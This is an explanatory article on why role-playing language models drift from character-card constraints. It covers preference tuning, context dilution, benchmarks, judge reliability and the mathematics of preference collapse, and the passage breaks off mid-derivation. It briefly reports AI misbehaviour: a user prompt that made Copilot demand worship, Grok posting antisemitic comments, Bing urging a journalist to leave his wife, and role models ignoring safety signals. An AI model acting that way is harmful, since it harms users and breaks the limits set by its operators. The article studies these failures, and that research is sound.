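# Why language models playing characters drift from their instructions: preference tuning, engagement training and long context

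## Characters set by instruction, and what it means for a constraint to erode

A persona model is a language model that plays a character, such as a figure from a novel, an invented friend, or a simulated pupil for trainee teachers to practise on. The model usually receives a written description of the character before the conversation begins. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a platform where people write and share characters, has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Many descriptions include explicit limits, for example that the character never lies or never flirts with the user. Users and researchers report that these limits can weaken as a conversation goes on. Some describe characters sliding into romance or melodrama, while others describe them slowly turning into polite assistants.

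### How a model comes to play a character

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This first stage of training is called pretraining. Predicting a novel or a forum thread well requires some understanding of the people in it, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. This ability appears early, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to character traits appear in the internal activity of OLMo-3, an open model, within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining.

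If you ask a base model what the capital of France is, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering, because such lists are common on the web. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how developers fixed this by laying the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and letting the model complete the assistant's lines. Chatbots still work this way, so the assistant is also a character, the one developers train the model to play by default.

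Two more stages shape it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good replies in example conversations written by people. In preference tuning, they train it on judgements of which of two responses is better. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank responses, then used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the comparisons without reinforcement learning.

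Preference tuning seems to affect character in particular. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that later training stages changed how strongly the traits were expressed but left the underlying directions in place, and that most of the suppression happened during DPO, a form of preference tuning. The study covered only four traits, but the result fits the view of Marks and colleagues that these stages select and refine one character, the assistant, from a large repertoire that the model keeps.

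### How the card reaches the model

Such a model can play a village doctor without further training. The writer describes the character and its limits in a character card, which software places at the start of what the model reads, normally in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that this block of instructions comes before all the messages in the conversation. A character constraint is an explicit instruction in the card that requires or forbids some behaviour.

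The model keeps no separate memory of the chat. For each reply the software sends the whole text again: card, conversation so far, newest message. All of that together is the context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, write the arrangement as

$$r_t = f(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reply in round $t$, $p$ the card, $h_{t-1}$ all earlier messages and replies, and $u_t$ the user's latest message. The card $p$ stays the same throughout, while $h$ grows with every round.

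Platforms differ in how they build $p$. Character.AI has fields for a name (up to 20 characters), a tagline (50), a description (500), a greeting (4,096) and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters for backstory and rules. To test whether every field reaches the model, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, put its age in a different field for each group of ten, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer. SillyTavern is a free program for chatting with characters on a model of the user's choice. According to its *Character Design*, it sends the name, description, personality and scenario with every request, but it sends the opening message only once, and by default it drops the sample dialogues when the chat fills the context window.

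### The village doctor

Suppose someone writes a card for Dr Hugh Penrice, 58, the only doctor in a small village. He is reserved and dry, he has been married to Ruth for thirty years, and the card contains the line "never flirts with the user".

The user plays a newcomer with a sprained wrist. Penrice straps it, says little and sends the patient home. A few visits later the newcomer brings soup as thanks, and he accepts it stiffly. Then a storm cuts the road, the two of them sit up in the surgery, and he talks about how quiet his house has become. By the thirtieth reply he is holding the newcomer's hand. In the fortieth he says he has been in love since the day he strapped the wrist. The newcomer is friendly throughout but never asks for romance, and the instruction about flirting is in the context for every reply.

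### What counts as erosion

A constraint erodes when the model becomes more likely to break it as the conversation goes on, even though the constraint is still in its context. In the notation above, let $v_t$ be the probability that the reply in round $t$ breaks the constraint, given $p$, $h_{t-1}$ and $u_t$. Erosion means that $v_t$ increases with $t$.

The definition is about probabilities because a model's replies normally involve chance, so one transcript proves little. Suppose the doctor has a fixed 2 per cent chance of flirting in any reply. Over forty replies, the chance of at least one lapse is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55 per cent, even without erosion. A user who sees good behaviour for an hour and then a declaration of love will naturally feel that something wore away, but only repeated runs can show whether it did. A chance lapse can also start real erosion, because it stays in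 the history, and Understanding AI describes how one out-of-character reply makes the next more likely.

The user's messages also change over the conversation. A remark by candlelight in round 39 invites flirtation more than a question about bandages in round 1, and $v_t$ could rise for that reason alone. Such a rise would still fit the definition, which doesn't specify a cause. To isolate the effect of the history, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut long dialogues off at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

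When a constraint erodes, the model usually stops following it without forgetting it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, continued the conversation, and then split it into two branches. In one, the model had to carry out the next task under the rule, and in the other it had to restate the rule. In 88.6 per cent of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. One weak model supplied many of those failures, but the figure is still 84.4 per cent without it. Penrice's model would probably answer correctly if asked in round 41 what the card forbids.

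Not every constraint erodes. In the same experiment, the average success rate barely changed, from 90.9 per cent at turn 3 to 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, ran conversations of 50 turns and found that accuracy on a single constraint fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. The longer conversations may explain the difference, but the models and constraints also differed. It is also unclear how far either result applies to the doctor. Canaverde and colleagues excluded constraints that models satisfy without being told. They would very likely have excluded "never flirts", because a model asked about a sprained wrist does not flirt anyway, and such a rule is tested only when the story gives the character an occasion to break it.

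### Four things that look like erosion

Some characters disobey from the first reply. The weakest model that Zhu and Yuan tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in only 62.4 per cent of cases, but it lost just 10 points between turn 3 and turn 12, so most of the shortfall was probably there at the start. One user whose complaint Kieserman and colleagues collected had a character propose after a single compliment, when there had been little time for its instructions to erode. A card can also contradict itself. When Kieserman and colleagues wrote different ages into different fields, no field reliably determined which age the character gave, and the more contradictions they added, the more often the character gave an age that appeared nowhere in the card. If Penrice's greeting has him wink at the patient, the problem is in the card.

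In other cases the constraint has left the context. If a writer conveys the doctor's reserve only through sample dialogues, SillyTavern drops them once the chat fills the window, and the model is then no longer receiving the rule rather than breaking it. This was a common problem when windows were very small. In a 2,048-token window, a 1,000-token card leaves room for about three exchanges. Luz de Araujo and colleagues could rule out truncation because, although their longest dialogues ran to 110,000 tokens, every model's window was larger than its own longest dialogue. Truncation is a little harder to rule out for the 26 per cent in SEQUOR. The user stated the constraint in the first turn, and the researchers used a sliding window whenever a conversation outgrew the model's context, so some of the longest conversations may have lost that turn.

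Erosion happens within one conversation, but a character can also change between conversations because the company changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Early in 2024 a prompt spread among users that made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship; Understanding AI reports that Microsoft patched it within days. In July 2025 the Grok account on X began posting antisemitic comments after an update added lines to its instructions, including one to keep things engaging. Its developer, xAI, called the update unauthorised. Character.AI has tightened its filters over the years, and some users found overnight that even cuddling was off limits. Someone who returns to Penrice after three weeks and finds him warmer or colder may be talking to a different model, or to the same one behind a different filter, even though his card hasn't changed.

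Erosion is hardest to distinguish from a change the user asks for. Zhu and Yuan treat a standing rule as binding only until the user updates or revokes it, which works when the user made the rule. If the newcomer's player also wrote the card and now types that Penrice should fall in love, a model that complies is following the newer instruction. But many cards come from someone else, and AI companies rank instructions by who gave them. Anthropic tells businesses that the system prompt takes precedence when it conflicts with what the user wants, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command running through OpenAI, developers and users. A model that drops an operator's rule at a user's request has broken the rule, but it did so because of the request, perhaps after a single message. Hints are harder to classify. Soup and a long evening do not amount to a request,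 and a writer puts "never flirts" into a card with such evenings in mind, so the Penrice conversation counts as a candidate for erosion.

### Two directions of drift

Researchers often use the wider term persona drift for any progressive loss of consistency with the assigned character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found it in 28-turn conversations in which models from 2026 played students with ADHD. When the software repeated the whole character description during the conversation, the rate of drift was 35 to 38 per cent lower, but drift still occurred. Drift can go in two directions, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of conversation.

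One way a character can drift is towards the assistant's manner. Penrice's short sentences lengthen, he offers a numbered list of wrist exercises, and he asks whether there is anything else he can help with. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. Measured personality moved away from the character and towards the model's default, which is how the model behaves in the same situation without the card. The characters also refused more harmful requests as the dialogues went on, approaching the refusal rate of the model without a card. The models lost more of the character when users brought practical tasks than when they interviewed the character about itself. This kind of drift doesn't break the "never flirts" rule, so a study that checked only that rule would miss that Penrice no longer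 sounds like a dry country doctor.

Characters can also drift the other way, towards romance or escalation, becoming more intimate, dramatic or aggressive. The best-known early case is a conversation of about two hours in 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot encouraged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model to simulate users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. Three models stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing, but moved away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or asked about the nature of AI. This is only indirect evidence about Penrice, because the study tracked the models' internal activity as they drifted from the ordinary assistant, and they had no character constraint to break. Still, his night in the surgery is more like the emotional conversations than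 the coding ones. Character.AI users also complain of drift in both directions, and Kieserman and colleagues heard more often about too little sexual content than too much.

There are three possible explanations for why a persona model stops following its card. The first is that fine-tuning creates behavioural attractors, patterns that conversations with a given model reach from different starting points and then stay in. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports something similar when models debate each other. The second is engagement-oriented fine-tuning, in which the company has trained the model on responses predicted to make users continue, return or react warmly, such as expressions of affection. The third is context dilution, in which a card of fixed length influences each reply less as more text accumulates after it. The three can act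 together. In Penrice's case, a long conversation might weaken the influence of the line about flirting, while training determines whether the model then declares love or lists wrist exercises.

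## How adherence to a character is measured

Researchers measure how well a model keeps to its character in several ways. The results often disagree because the methods measure different failures, such as a doctor character declaring his love or giving a numbered list of wrist exercises.

### What each kind of measure detects

The most direct measure counts breaches. Researchers write down what the character must and must not do, and a second language model, the judge, marks any rule that a reply breaks. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gave each role four principles, and its judge scored every reply on each principle as full adherence, a partial violation or a clear breach. One role was a game villain who had to stay menacing and in character but also respect the player's safety signals. Two open models kept playing the villain despite those signals in 58 and 62 per cent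 of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stepped out of the role in 73 per cent. These are opposite failures, and a single adherence score would have hidden the difference. Counting breaches misses whatever the rules leave out, such as Penrice's slide into an assistant's manner.

Ratings cover more of the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a judge model rate replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge (whether the reply fits the character's background), style (whether it reflects the character's personality and values) and in-character consistency (whether it avoids remarks about being a language model). The list of wrist exercises would lose marks for style. The declaration of love would probably lose some too, since Penrice is reserved and married, but it would keep full marks for in-character consistency. The average of the three ratings could stay fairly high even for a reply that the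 card's writer would consider a total breach of character.

It is hard to rate whether a model stays within a character's knowledge, because the model usually has knowledge the character should lack. *CHARM* (2026) therefore separates two failures. A model may not recognise that a question lies outside the character's knowledge, or it may recognise this and answer anyway. A rating of the final answer can't distinguish these failures. Zhu and Yuan made a similar distinction when they asked models to restate the rule they had just broken.

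Another approach is to interview the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked it 44 open-ended questions after different amounts of conversation, and a judge turned the answers into scores on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared these scores with the character's known profile and with the answers of the same model without a character card. The second comparison is especially useful because it shows whether a drifting character is becoming more like the model without a card.

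But a character's description of himself may not match his behaviour. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models kept giving suitable answers to direct questions while their spontaneous behaviour drifted. Penrice, for example, might describe himself as reserved while holding the newcomer's hand. To assess their simulated pupils with ADHD, Leins and colleagues used a clinical scale designed for outside observers. After every four turns, four judge models scored 18 symptoms using only those turns, without seeing the persona instructions. When nobody intervened, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. The method requires a suitable scale, which would be hard to find for a dry country doctor.

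Some rules need no judge, because a program can check them. *ComplexIF* (2026) uses programs where it can and a judge for instructions such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. A task with $k$ constraints counts as passed only if the reply $r$ to the conversation $x$ satisfies all of them:

$$\text{pass}(x,r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x,r)$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the reply meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is a strict standard. A model that keeps each of ten rules 95 per cent of the time, independently, passes only about 60 per cent of tasks. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found with program checks that some models increasingly broke formatting bans as conversations grew, while they kept following instructions to include something. That is a reason to worry about "never flirts", which is also a ban, but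 no simple program can check it. A search for "darling" would miss the hand-holding and might catch Penrice talking to his dog.

The last kind of measure needs neither rules nor a judge. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the character what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life. They ask before the conversation begins and again as it proceeds, and for each question they compute

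$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ the embedding. The score is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and at most 2. The model receives its card and the history for each probe, but in a separate call, so the answers never enter the conversation and can't disturb it.

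This score takes little compute, but it measures how much Penrice's answers have changed without showing how. A value of 0.2 could mean that he has become warmer or that he has started to sound like an assistant. The score also compares his later answers with his first one rather than with his card, so a character who was wrong from the beginning can have no measured drift. Some change is legitimate, since a man who has just sat through a storm with a stranger might reasonably say something new about what motivates him.

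### The same question after ever longer conversations

With any of these measures, researchers can mistake the effect of a change in the user's messages for an effect of conversation length. The dialogue-conditioning protocol of Luz de Araujo and colleagues addresses this in five steps.

1. The researchers give the model a character and send it 102 user messages from a fixed list, keeping each reply in the history. One list contains interview questions, such as the character's favourite book. The other contains ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread.
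2. They repeat this with the messages in a different order, and again without a character. Eight characters and the version without one, two lists and two orders make 36 long dialogues per model.
3. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points. With $t$ rounds and $n$ cuts, the cuts fall at $k_i = \lfloor i\,t/(n-1) \rfloor$ for $i = 0, \dots, n-1$. For 102 rounds that means 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102.
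4. They place each of these prefixes before the same test questions. Every question starts from the saved prefix, so the answer to one question never becomes part of the history for the next.
5. They score the answers and average them for each prefix:

$$\mathcal{M}(p, h_k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} s\left(f(p, h_k, x)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test questions, $h_k$ the first $k$ rounds, $p$ the card, $f$ the model's answer and $s$ its score.

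For a given character, the card and the questions are the same at every cut. The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next token each time and removes most of the randomness. If the model answers a question before any conversation but refuses it after 102 rounds, the conversation in between is probably the reason. The runs without a character show how much the model's behavior changes with conversation length alone. The same 36 dialogues can be reused for hundreds of test questions.

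The method isolates the effect of the whole conversation so far. A prefix of 90 rounds puts more text between the character card and the question than a prefix of 11, but it also contains more topics and more of the model's own lapses, so the method can't separate the effects of length, topics and lapses. The scripted user also never responds to the character. With Penrice, one could ask "Will you stay for dinner?" after 0, 11 and 22 rounds, but nothing in the earlier rounds, such as soup or a storm, would lead up to the question.

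### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 250 of the same answers by hand. The overall agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual convention 0.65 is substantial, but it averages over very different tasks. Kappa was 0.96 for spotting refusals, 0.44 for choosing the better of two answers to a question about the character, and 0.12 for choosing the better answer to a general instruction, where both answers were often equally good. On the ratings of knowledge, style and in-character consistency, judge and human gave the same score 64 per cent of the time and were within one point 94 per cent of the time. I.e. the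 refusal curves are on firm ground, and a small shift in style means something only over many replies.

With a single human rater, it is also unclear how much two people would have disagreed. Ghate and colleagues found that their judge agreed with each annotator 76.1 per cent of the time and that the annotators agreed with each other 77.0 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the task rather than the judge.

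Agreement among several judges doesn't prove that they are accurate. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots for behaviour such as flattery and claims to have feelings. Judges from three companies ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. Yet on flattery, where two people agreed 90 per cent of the time, each judge agreed with people only 65 to 70 per cent of the time. These agreement rates are rough, because the check covered just 20 replies per behaviour, but they suggest that judges can share a weakness and still agree on a ranking. In the study by Leins and colleagues, the four models that played the pupils also judged them. The reliability of the judges' average score was 0.973, which shows that they were consistent with one another, but they may have made the same errors.

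False alarms are a bigger problem when breaches are rare. Canaverde and colleagues tested judges on replies written deliberately to obey or break a constraint. The judge they chose caught 98.8 per cent of the violations, but it also marked 11.5 per cent of the obedient replies as violations. If Penrice flirts in 1 per cent of his replies and the judge makes the same errors on him, it would flag about 12 per cent of his replies, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be false. The false-alarm rate for flirting may well be lower, since the constraints in the study were often odd and some of the "obedient" replies may in fact have broken them.

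A judge that is accurate where breaches of character are common may be useless for showing that they have become rare. Luo and Laban ran into this problem when they used a judge to detect "echoing", in which one of two conversing models slips into the other's role. In a sample where echoing was common, 97.4 per cent of the judge's positive verdicts were correct. They then changed the history each model received, labelling every message as its own or its partner's. The judge still flagged between 3 and 24 per cent of conversations, depending on the pair of models, but human annotators found no echoing in the flagged conversations.

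### One per cent per reply

Even with a perfect judge, the choice of statistic matters. Suppose Penrice's chance of flirting in each reply is 1 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent assumed earlier, and doesn't depend on what came before. Over 100 replies, the chance of at least one lapse is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 per cent. Half of all conversations would contain a lapse by reply 69. A test of eight replies would find one in fewer than 8 per cent of conversations. The same model can look safe in a short test and unreliable to someone who chats with it every evening.

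Three imaginary models each play Penrice for 100 replies. The steady model is the one just described. The sticky model has a 0.2 per cent chance per reply of starting to flirt, and once it starts, it flirts in every later reply. The hasty model flirts only in its third reply, and does so in 30 per cent of conversations.

| Model | Replies that flirt | Conversations with any flirting | Average first lapse, where there is one | Average first lapse, counting a clean conversation as 100 |
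|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1% | 63% | reply 42 | 63 |
| Sticky | 9.5% | 18% | reply 49 | 91 |
| Hasty | 0.3% | 30% | reply 3 | 71 |

Each model does worst on one of the first three measures. The sticky model flirts in the most replies, the steady model in the most conversations, and the hasty model soonest. The last two columns differ only in how they treat conversations without flirting, and this difference determines whether the hasty model ranks above or below the steady one.

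*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of criteria for staying in role that a system meets in spoken role-play, and the average turn at which it first fails. Conversations average about 22 turns, and if one has no failure, its full length is used as the turn of first failure. MiniCPM-o-4.5 met 56.5 per cent of the criteria and first failed at turn 6.6 on average. A system built on Qwen3.5-2B met 58.6 per cent but failed sooner, at turn 6.0, though these differences are small and could be noise. The best system met 80.3 per cent but still first failed at turn 10.4 on average, about halfway through a typical conversation.

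The 63 per cent figure also depends on lapses being independent. If one lapse makes the next more likely, lapses come in runs. If Penrice still flirted in about 1 per cent of replies, but in runs of ten, only about 10 per cent of conversations would contain any flirting, though those conversations would be much worse. Replies from the same conversation would also not be independent evidence, so a thousand replies from ten conversations would provide much less evidence than one reply from each of a thousand conversations. *StateWise* (2026), a study of constraints that change during a dialogue, accounts for this by calculating its margins of error over whole conversations.

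Runs of lapses can also mislead anyone looking for a cause. In the sticky model, the share of replies that flirt rises from 0.2 per cent at the first reply to 18 per cent at the hundredth, even though the chance of starting to flirt never changes. This rise can be mistaken for the card slowly losing its influence. To check, researchers can take only the conversations that have not yet broken the rule and measure how many break it in the next reply. If context dilution is the cause, that share should rise with length. In the sticky model it stays at 0.2 per cent.

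Some tests can't detect runs of lapses because the tested model never has to continue from its own lapse. In *ComplexIF*, the earlier assistant replies are fixed text, and in the multi-turn part of Huang and colleagues' benchmark, they are ChatGPT's replies from real conversations. With fixed histories, however, researchers can replace a lapse with a clean reply and see whether the next reply improves. Without that comparison, a run of lapses might only mean that some stories make lapses more likely than others.

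### Simulated users and cards that forbid little

Most studies use a script or another model in place of the user. Ghate and colleagues had one model play users and a second check that each message was plausible, and human annotators found 87 per cent of the messages acceptably natural. But by the last round, 60 per cent of the conversations were variations on scenarios that had already tested the role hard. The 73 per cent rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore reflects scenarios selected for difficulty, and ordinary players would probably see a lower one. The conversations also had only eight turns, and the average first violation came between turns 1.8 and 4.7, which looks more like disobedience from the start than gradual drift.

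Huang and colleagues took messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and reworded some of them without changing the meaning. The verdict on the model's reply changed in 21.9 per cent of comparisons, about equally often in each direction. Random variation in the model's replies may explain some of these changes, but a single wording of "Will you stay for dinner?" is still a poor test. Their benchmark tests a chatbot speaking as itself and counts claims to have a body or a family as violations unless the user has asked for role-play. Penrice could therefore fail for mentioning Ruth.

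The cards that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used describe Lestat's flamboyance and HAL's paranoia, and the main prohibition in the accompanying instructions is against revealing that the character is an AI. Their fidelity ratings therefore mostly measure drift in style and can't show much about whether models obey prohibitions. Canaverde and colleagues filtered out rules that models follow even without being told, but for "never flirts" a better solution is to write scenes that invite flirting and run them with and without that line in the card. If Penrice flirts in 20 per cent of replies without the line and 5 per cent with it, the line has an effect. If he flirts in 1 per cent either way, the scenes prompt too little flirting to test the line.

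Drift in style and breaches of a prohibition also need different statistics. Style varies by degree, so it makes sense to average it over many replies, and a user might never notice a loss of a tenth of a point. A declaration of love is a single event, and one may be enough to ruin the character. Style can also worsen while breaches become rarer. If Penrice drifts towards the assistant's manner, his style rating falls, but he probably becomes less likely to flirt.

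### Few tests of "never" in long role-play

Few benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test a standing prohibition in long role-play. Wang and colleagues come closest, with 310 roles, some of which limit how the character may treat the user, and scenes that put pressure on those limits. However, their scores combine adherence to prohibitions with adherence to the rest of the role. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses explicit prohibitions, such as a healthcare assistant that must not diagnose, but its three roles are service jobs and its simulated questioner is hostile, unlike Penrice's friendly newcomer. In *AnthroDial* (2026), respect for relationship boundaries is one of two checkboxes in an item weighted 5, while an item on unpunctuated chat style is weighted 50.

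Studies of prohibitions mostly leave out characters or long conversations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why negative instructions fail, using 2,500 single-word prompts and one small model. Canaverde and colleagues ran 50-turn conversations, but the model played no character, and their filters removed constraints containing sexual vocabulary. None of these studies follows a fictional character with a rule like "never flirts" through 50 or more turns and reports breaches turn by turn. Most of the evidence for the three explanations of drift therefore comes from style, formatting rules and refusals, and applies to Penrice only by analogy.

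## How preference tuning narrows what a model says

If you give a chatbot the same story prompt several times, you will often get much the same story. When Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a preference-tuned model for two sentences about a doctor and a close family member, it often named the doctor Amelia and gave her the same ailing father. Researchers use the term "diversity collapse" for this loss of variety among responses to one prompt. For a persona model, the worry is that the same training could also narrow the model to one way of behaving, and that a line in the character card might be too weak to change it.

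### The objective and its optimum

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning starts from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Developers use people's comparisons of its responses to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts how much people will like it. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the goal is

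$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is everything the model reads before it replies, which for a persona model includes the card and the conversation so far. $y$ is a complete reply, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it. $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over replies the model in training would produce. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over those replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the model in training puts more probability on replies that are unlikely under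 the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best the model can do is to make the divergence zero by matching $\pi^*$. DPO does without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

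### How a majority grows

Reward models normally rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices. Let $\Delta$ be the score of reply $y_1$ minus the score of reply $y_2$. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Now divide the optimal probability of $y_1$ by that of $y_2$. The factor $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is

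$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The tuned model's odds of giving one reply over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often, 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58, so the tuned model gives the first reply about 98 per cent of the time.

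Slocum and colleagues prove the same result in slightly different notation. In their example, $\beta=0.1$ and one reply has an 80 per cent preference. The formula gives odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, which agrees with their report that the preferred reply makes up 99.9999 per cent of outputs. They also report that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a reply with a 51 per cent preference makes up about 98 per cent of outputs.

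This happens even with a perfect reward model, which the derivation assumed. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) made this point and named the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's reply every time, even if the preference is only 51 to 49.

The formula also gives the same result for very different situations. A 60 per cent share could mean that six people in ten firmly want the first reply, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks it slightly more often. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Hardly anyone cares which one a sentence uses, but if raters lean slightly towards one, the optimal model will use it nearly always.

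### Two groups of raters and one card

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. On the night of the storm, the newcomer and Dr Penrice are sitting up in the surgery, and Dr Penrice's possible replies fall into two groups, those that flirt and those that don't. We assume that replies within each group earn the same reward, so the two-reply formula applies to the groups. Without the card, the reference model would flirt in 30 per cent of replies. With the card's line "never flirts with the user", it would flirt in 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19.

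Suppose raters prefer the flirting reply 60 to 40 regardless of the card's instructions, perhaps because they see only the last few messages. With $\beta=0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of flirting by 58, raising them from 1:19 to 58:19. Penrice then flirts about 75 per cent of the time, even though the instructions still prohibit it.

Preference tuning can also make a model follow the constraint much more closely than the reference model did, if other raters see the card and penalise violations. If they prefer the reserved reply 60 to 40, the same factor of 58 applies in the other direction, and flirtation falls from 5 per cent of replies to about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100.

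| Raters who prefer the flirting reply | Tuned model flirts, β = 0.1 | Tuned model flirts, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 7.3% |
| 55% | 28% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 45% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 0.09% | 3.4% |

A few careful raters can move the result from one end of the table to the other. Suppose most raters still prefer flirtation 60 to 40, but some read the card and always choose the reply that obeys it. If one rater in six does this, the overall preference is even and flirtation stays at 5 per cent. If one in four does, it falls to 0.7 per cent. The reward model also has to learn from these comparisons that the card matters, and how real reward models for social chat score such replies has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the formula.

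The formula applies separately at each point in the conversation, so it doesn't by itself imply that a constraint will erode. But it suggests one way that could happen. For example, raters might prefer a reserved doctor 55 to 45 while he is changing a bandage, but a flirtatious one 60 to 40 by candlelight. If the reference model flirts in 5 per cent of replies in both scenes, the tuned model flirts in 0.7 per cent of replies in the bandage scene and 75 per cent in the candlelit one. A modest change in raters' preferences produces a large change in the character's behaviour, even though the card's influence hasn't weakened.

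In this example, the character card divides the odds of flirting by about eight in both the reference model and the tuned model, so its influence is exactly as strong after tuning as before. Without the card, the tuned model would flirt in about 96 per cent of replies. Xiao and colleagues treat the reference model's influence as a bias because it pulls the output away from what people prefer, but for Penrice, part of that influence is the card's intended effect.

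These figures describe the optima that the objective pushes a model toward. Actual training stops after a limited number of steps, so a real model may fall well short of them.

### Familiar text and narrow targets

Raters' preferences may themselves favour sameness. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

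$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the reply really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained to predict a vast amount of text assigns high probability to ordinary text. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

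$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

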